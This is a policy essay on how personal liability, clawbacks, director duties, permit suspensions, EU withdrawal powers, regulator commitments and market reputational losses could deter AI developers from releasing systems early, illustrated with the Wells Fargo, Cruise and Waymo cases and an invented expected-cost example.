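Since December 2023, companies listed on the main American stock exchanges have had to reclaim some executive bonuses when they correct their accounts. The rule covers the three financial years before the company had to make the correction. It applies to current and former executives whether or not they did anything wrong, and companies may not indemnify them. Executives return only the amount they received above what they would have received under the corrected accounts.

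This clawback rule would not apply to the executive in the invented example. If customers really paid for the new system, then the company reported its revenue correctly and would not have to correct its accounts after a later disaster. An AI clawback would need a different trigger, such as a finding that the company skipped required tests.

Clawbacks can also shift misconduct elsewhere. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks manipulated their accounts less, but more often made business decisions, such as cutting research, to improve their reported profits. Similarly, a developer whose executives lose pay for skipping a named test may run that test and neglect others.

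The Wells Fargo case shows that a company can penalize its executives much faster than an authority can. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. Within three weeks, the board cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. By April 2017 the totals had risen to roughly $69 million for Stumpf and $67 million for Tolstedt.

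The bank's federal supervisor fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life in January 2020. It fined Tolstedt $17 million and banned her in March 2023, and a court later sentenced her to three years' probation for obstructing a bank examination. She had lost most of the money almost six years before the fine. But the board acted only after regulators had made the scandal public, and its own investigation traced the practice back to 2002. By the time it acted, both executives had collected years of pay that the misconduct may have increased.

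The best evidence on what happens to managers accused by an authority comes from accounting fraud. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been fired. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28%, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

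These consequences are severe, but the study includes only people the authorities caught. If only about a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate, a manager who commits fraud has roughly a 31% chance of losing her job over it. The study also can't show how many other managers these sanctions deterred.

Accounting fraud hurts shareholders, who can dismiss the manager responsible. Shapira and Zingales cite research finding that companies and their managers suffer little loss of reputation when they harm outsiders instead, for example by polluting. An executive whose AI system helped a criminal steal from strangers may therefore have less to fear from her shareholders than one who lied to them about profits.

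### Directors' oversight duties

Company law can also make directors and officers personally liable. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, they breach this duty if they set up no system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's reports. In 2023 a Delaware court held that senior officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

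Shareholders who sue directors on the company's behalf for poor oversight have to show bad faith, which is harder to prove than carelessness. For many years they almost always lost. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. A board that never discussed the safety of its AI models before a release would be in a similar position.

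Delaware law also forbids directors to knowingly break the law, even if the company would profit. A board would breach its duty if it chose to violate a rule because a late fine was cheaper than complying. This prohibition doesn't apply when an early release is dangerous but legal.

The duty has several weaknesses as a deterrent. Any damages go to the company, which may have gained from the release, and the victims receive nothing. Insurers often pay, as they did when Boeing's directors settled a suit over their oversight of the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed. In that case, insurance covered the whole $237.5 million. Delaware courts also usually apply a three-year time limit, although they can extend it if the directors concealed the wrongdoing.

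Shapira and Zingales want courts to strengthen the duty, mainly so that bad news from the bottom of a company reaches the top. Even a suit that recovers nothing from directors could have this effect if boards respond by demanding written safety reports. Those reports would also make it easier to prove later what the directors knew.

### Objections to personal liability

An executive who could lose $20 million may refuse a release that society would want. For example, she could lose most of her savings if a medical system fails, but she receives only a small part of the benefit to patients if it works. A rule that takes her pay whenever harm occurs makes her more reluctant, because careful testing never removes all the risk. If the rule applies only when she skipped required tests, she can run them and release the system without risking her pay. The UK's "reasonable steps" standard has a similar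 purpose, though it leaves managers less certain of what they must do. Some of this reluctance would remain, and the most cautious people might decline the job.

Companies may also choose a scapegoat. A developer could appoint a head of safety who signs every release but can't stop one, and then blame him after an accident. Regulators can limit this by making companies record in advance who has the power to decide. The UK regime requires such records, but the government plans to remove the detailed requirements from the statute and let regulators set their own. Large companies can still spread a decision across so many committees that nobody clearly made it, which is harder to do in a small firm.

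The most serious objection to personal liability is that executives who fear it will put less in writing. DuPont's frank emails helped its victims win in court, and lawyers have warned clients about such emails ever since. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a larger fine never makes a company easier to audit, and the same could be true of a personal penalty.

A law could require the executive to sign the test results before release, and treat a missing or false report as a violation. The Staley and Fuenmayor cases suggest that regulators can prove this kind of violation against a chief executive. Authorities also learn about violations from employees. The FCA received 1,369 reports from whistleblowers in the year to March 2026, and more than 40% led directly to action. Shapira and Zingales propose going further for pollution by letting insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share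 of the money if they win.

### AI laws that reach individuals

The main Western AI laws penalize companies. The EU's AI Act fines the providers and users of AI systems. An individual who supplies a system in her own name can count as a provider, but the Act sets no separate fine for the executives of a company that supplies one. California's and New York's frontier AI laws penalize the developer, as would Senator Warner's bill on registering models. The criminal charges Australia announced in November 2026 also apply to companies.

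Some broader laws can make individuals in the AI industry liable. The UK's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, including those that search the web or let users share content. If a company names a senior manager in response to the regulator's demand for information, she can face up to two years in prison for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers properly. Like the cases against Staley and Fuenmayor, the offence concerns information and does not punish a reckless release.

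Financial firms' managers are also personally responsible for how their firms use AI. The FCA's work on how senior managers can meet their duties as AI spreads is one of the main topics Simmons & Simmons lists for early 2026. If a bank's lending model harms customers, the FCA can pursue the manager responsible for lending, but the regime doesn't let it pursue executives at the company that built the model.

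China's rules come closer to covering developers' executives. Its 2023 measures on generative AI refer violations to existing laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law. For serious violations of that law, authorities can fine the managers directly responsible up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and bar them from senior posts for a period. The fine would hardly matter to the executive in the invented example, because a 10% chance of paying it in year six is worth only about $6,000 at release. The ban could cost her far more if she were still pursuing her career.

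## Sanctions that take effect before a final judgment

A fine or ban in year six comes long after the release that caused it, but some sanctions cost a company money within days because they don't wait for a final ruling. An authority can order the company to stop offering a product or to withdraw one that customers already use, or it can suspend a licence the company needs to operate. Even without an order, customers can punish the company by buying less from it, and investors can do so by charging it more for loans or selling its shares.

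A fine takes money for past conduct, and in many countries the company keeps that money until its appeals end. A stop order or suspension takes away future earnings, and it usually stays in force while the company appeals. Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT was one such order.

Requiring approval before release makes every developer, however careful, wait until the authority is satisfied, while relying on suspension lets every developer release and stops only those whose systems cause trouble. California uses both for self-driving cars. A manufacturer cannot deploy one on public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved a permit, which the department can later suspend.

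### A suspension in the invented example

Suppose the developer's new system would earn $100 million in profit a month for 40 months, or $4 billion. There are no fines, but an authority will withdraw the system for good if it causes harm. If the harm would appear on the day of release and have an obvious cause, the developer would lose the full $4 billion, so a 10% chance of harm has an expected cost of $400 million. That exceeds the $300 million gain from releasing now, so the developer waits. Discounting the lost profits at 15% a year lowers the expected cost to $318 million, which is still more than the gain.

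A late withdrawal order deters less than a prompt one, and this threat fails within months.

| Order comes | Profit lost | Expected cost | Expected cost, discounted at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $4 billion | $400 million | $318 million |
| After 6 months | $3.4 billion | $340 million | $260 million |
| After 12 months | $2.8 billion | $280 million | $207 million |
| After 32 months | $800 million | $80 million | $52 million |
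| After 40 months | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A developer that discounts at 15% would wait only if it expected the order within about eight weeks of release. In the earlier timeline based on the Irish cases, investigators traced the harm after about 32 months, by which time the system had earned most of its profit. If investigators traced half of all harms immediately and never traced the rest, the expected cost would be $200 million before discounting, and the developer would release early. Investigators would have to trace at least three-quarters of harms immediately to deter the developer.

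A temporary suspension is much weaker. If the authority halted sales for six months after a harm, the developer would lose $600 million, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $60 million. But the authority could also act before any harm, as soon as it learned that the developer had skipped required tests. If it were certain to stop sales for the six months the tests took, the developer would lose $600 million to gain $300 million. A 50% chance of such an order would cancel the gain.

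### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise staff met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed ended at the first stop, and they did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect.

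The DMV gave two main reasons for the suspension. It considered the cars unsafe for the public, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

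Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the United States, although the order covered only California. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent an estimated $10 billion since 2016, according to IoT World Today. The fines that California's utilities regulator, the federal road safety agency and federal prosecutors imposed in 2024 came to only about $2.1 million, though the same article refers to "large fines". The suspension must have mattered far more to Cruise than the fines did.

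It is less clear how much the suspension contributed to the closure. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, blamed growing competition and the time and cost of expanding the business, according to Fortune (2024), and GM expected to save $1 billion a year by leaving. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* describes the unit as already losing money. A suspension takes no current profit from such a company and may even reduce its losses, but it delays the company's work. Cruise lost more than a year of driverless operation while its rival Waymo kept expanding.

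The case also shows a weakness in fast sanctions. An authority that decides within three weeks relies heavily on what the company tells it in the first few days, when the company has the most to lose by being frank. The DMV discouraged companies from withholding information by treating the incomplete account as a separate reason for suspension, but it could do so only because another agency knew what had happened.

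### Waymo in 2026

Alphabet's Waymo has faced a narrower order. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the first incident, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways. The same day, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere it had sold them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

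The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It did not have to show that anyone had been hurt. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

The November ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions, and Waymo had made corrections, after similar incidents on 18 May. TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them entering highway construction zones. Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026) reports more recalls after the ban.

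The May restrictions therefore didn't prevent the November incidents. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars out of construction zones, and probably believed it had fixed the fault. A sanction can't make engineers find a fault they think is gone, but it can influence how much evidence a company demands before it resumes a service. In this case, the cost of the first halt did not lead Waymo to demand enough.

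Both companies stopped in states where nobody had ordered them to. They may have feared similar orders elsewhere, lawsuits, or the loss of passengers' trust. One state's order led to greater losses for them than that state could have imposed directly.

### Why California could act within days

Because Cruise and Waymo operated under permits, the DMV only had to change those permits. It did not have to prove in court that a company had broken the law, and it could require the company to show that its cars were safe before they returned to the road. Developers of general-purpose AI models usually need no such permit, so an authority has to start with an investigation.

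The incidents also happened in public with the company's own car at the scene, so investigators could easily tell whose system was responsible. A video of the Waymo car at the traffic break circulated widely on social media. As with ChatGPT's leaked conversation titles, the speed of the response doesn't show how quickly authorities could act on harms that are hard to trace.

The DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission had overlapping powers over robotaxis, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had asked the commission to require proof of safety before it let robotaxis expand, and when the DMV suspended Cruise, the city attorney was still asking the commission to reverse the expansion. Unlike the Irish regulator, which has to consult its European counterparts, the DMV could act without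 the commission's consent, so the overlap did not slow it down.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes later rules that require manufacturers to report more data and to keep driverless cars out of areas closed for an emergency. A company whose cars enter such an area may have its permit restricted or suspended. Fewer companies now face that threat than the number of permits suggests, because most still test with a driver. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but named Waymo as the only one with a permit to deploy driverless cars.

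### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models, order it to make corrections and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction limits how or where the provider offers the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also applies to customers who already have the model.

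Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. It can offer the provider a structured dialogue first. If the provider promises adequate measures, the Commission can make those promises legally binding and close the matter. A binding promise can take effect much sooner than a fine, and breaking it is easier to prove than a failure to test properly.

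A Commission decision stays in force while a provider challenges it in the EU's courts, unless a judge suspends it. A withdrawal could therefore cost the provider its sales during years of litigation, whereas it might not have to pay a fine until the litigation ends.

The Commission can't seize a model as California's police can impound a car. A provider that ignores its request faces a fine, which for the developer in the invented example is at most $600 million. If the system still had $4 billion of profit to earn, defying the request and paying the fine once would be profitable. The fine alone may therefore not deter a company, but few would defy the Commission so openly, because it could open a new case and their European business customers would worry about their own legal position.

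A withdrawal also does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. For such a model, only a rule that applies before release could prevent the harm.

Europe only partly shares California's other advantage, a regulator that can act alone. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle many of the systems that other companies build with them. If a dangerous product combines one company's model with another company's software, officials may first have to decide which authority should act.

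### Ten developers and the UK regulator

An authority can also get companies to change without issuing an order. On 8 October 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). They agreed to tell people more clearly how they use personal data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and check their safeguards more strictly. The ICO did not fine any of them for this, and it is monitoring whether they keep their commitments.

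The ICO had chosen eleven developers based on their market share, their risk of breaking the rules, and their use of higher-risk training data. It stopped its informal work with one of them, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation of Grok that was still open in October. The changes by the other ten took about two years of scrutiny, so they weren't especially fast either, though they involved no appeals. DeepSeek was among the ten, whereas Clearview, which also had no EU base, ignored several European regulators.

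This is a weak deterrent. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy to explain why it uses the data of people who aren't its customers, and Apple promised to add details about its training data and filters to its documents. Neither change takes a model off the market. A developer that expected nothing worse would have no reason to delay a release.

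The ICO has gone further in other cases. ICO (2026) says its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta stopped some data processing until the organisations could meet their legal obligations. Such a pause delays a developer. But the ICO concedes that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. The ICO would find it hard to order every developer to stop because of a difficulty the whole industry shares.

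### What customers and investors punish

Investors can react to news of misconduct the same day, before any authority opens a case. Economists measure the reaction with event studies, which compare a company's share price after the news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Part of any fall reflects the fines and damages that investors expect the company to pay. The rest is the reputational loss, which comes from lower sales and more expensive loans.

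In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misleading accounts. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5 million per company, but the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. About $2.71 of the additional loss came from damaged reputation and $0.36 from expected legal penalties.

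The result was very different for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies accused of breaking environmental law also lost market value, but only about as much as they later paid in legal penalties, so customers and investors imposed almost no additional penalty.

The difference depends mostly on who was harmed. A company suffers a reputational loss when the people who deal with it come to expect bad treatment. An investor deceived by false accounts will demand a higher return next time, and a cheated customer will go elsewhere. People who live downstream from a polluting factory have no business to withdraw from it, and the factory's customers still get the same paper or steel.

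Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) tested this explanation in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They used British financial regulators' cases, in which the public usually learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. Firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the fine, while firms that had harmed other people suffered no such loss.

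An AI company's victims could be its customers, as when its chatbot leaks users' conversations, or strangers, as when its model helps a criminal attack a hospital that has never used it. Suppose the company in the invented example would owe a $500 million penalty in either case, with no delay. If it had harmed strangers, a 10% chance of that penalty would have an expected cost of $50 million. If it had harmed customers, and its reputational loss were 7.5 times the penalty as in accounting fraud, the total would be $4.25 billion and the expected cost $425 million, enough to deter the release. The second figure is only a rough guide because the multiple comes from a different kind of misconduct.

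The line between customers and strangers is less clear for AI than for a paper mill. Banks and hospitals that build AI systems into their services could be sued if those systems hurt someone, so they might leave a developer whose model had harmed strangers. The developer would then suffer a reputational loss that one would not expect from the pollution studies, though nobody has measured it.

Data protection fines fall in between, since the victims are often users who pay nothing. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford and colleagues, 2021) found that share prices fell by about 1% on average in the days after a fine became public, and in most cases the lost market value was far larger than the fine. But a 1% fall is hard to separate from ordinary movements in a share price, and some of it may reflect fear of further fines or of having to give up a profitable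 use of data.

The developer's value also falls only when the fine comes. If the developer were worth $50 billion, a 1% fall would cost its owners $500 million. A 10% chance of that loss in year six would be an expected loss of about $22 million, discounted to the release date.

Investors can do more to deter recklessness when they learn of the harm early. Suppose everyone knows at once that the developer caused the $5 billion harm, and investors expect it to pay the full penalty in year six. They would immediately mark down its shares by the penalty's present value. Discounted at 8.4%, the average cost of capital that companies reported, that value is about $3.1 billion, so a 10% chance of the penalty has an expected cost of $308 million. Managers who care about the share price would then delay deployment, even if they discounted the fine itself at 15%. This would not shorten the time it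 takes to discover the cause of a harm.

### The costs of acting fast

An authority that acts before the facts are settled will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it wrongly withdraws 4% of the systems that have done no harm, and each withdrawal costs $4 billion. A developer that ran every test would still expect to lose $160 million. This hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer that skipped the tests would face the same risk of a mistake on top of the risk of real harm. Testing would still save it $384 million in expected losses, and the rate of mistaken withdrawals would have to reach 25% before early release became more profitable. The mistakes do harm careful developers, some of which might decide not to release a useful system at all.

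A prompt hearing reduces that damage. If the authority had to reverse a mistake within 21 days, as a hearing on California's timetable might allow, a wrongful order would cost the developer about $70 million instead of $4 billion. The expected cost of mistakes would fall from $160 million to about $3 million. Complex AI cases might take longer to hear, though, because the two sides could disagree about whether a model is dangerous as well as about what it did.

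A mistaken or overly broad order can also lead to deaths. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The figure is the company's own and covers much more than freeways. If it also holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to human drivers during the ban will be worse off, and the DMV has to weigh that against the danger to road workers.

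Companies have less chance to defend themselves when an order comes before the hearing. Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shared the video promptly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video for officials but had been hampered by a poor internet connection. It also found that they had failed to say aloud that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. The DMV was right about the omission that mattered, though a slower inquiry would have given a fuller picture of how it happened. The AI Act generally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases. This protects the company but delays action by at least two weeks.

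The hardest problem may be that officials hesitate to use such a drastic power. Withdrawing a system that millions of people use at work causes obvious disruption from the first day, and nobody sees the disaster that the order may have prevented. A developer gains some protection by releasing early, because officials become less likely to order a withdrawal as more customers depend on the system. In the invented example, the threat of losing $4 billion deters the developer only if it thinks the authority is at least 75% likely to carry it out.

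Officials find a narrow order easier to issue. When the DMV kept Waymo off the freeways, Waymo's cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune. An AI regulator could similarly disable one dangerous feature or bar a model from one kind of use. But a developer that expects to lose only a tenth of its $4 billion under a narrow order has an expected loss of $40 million and would release early.
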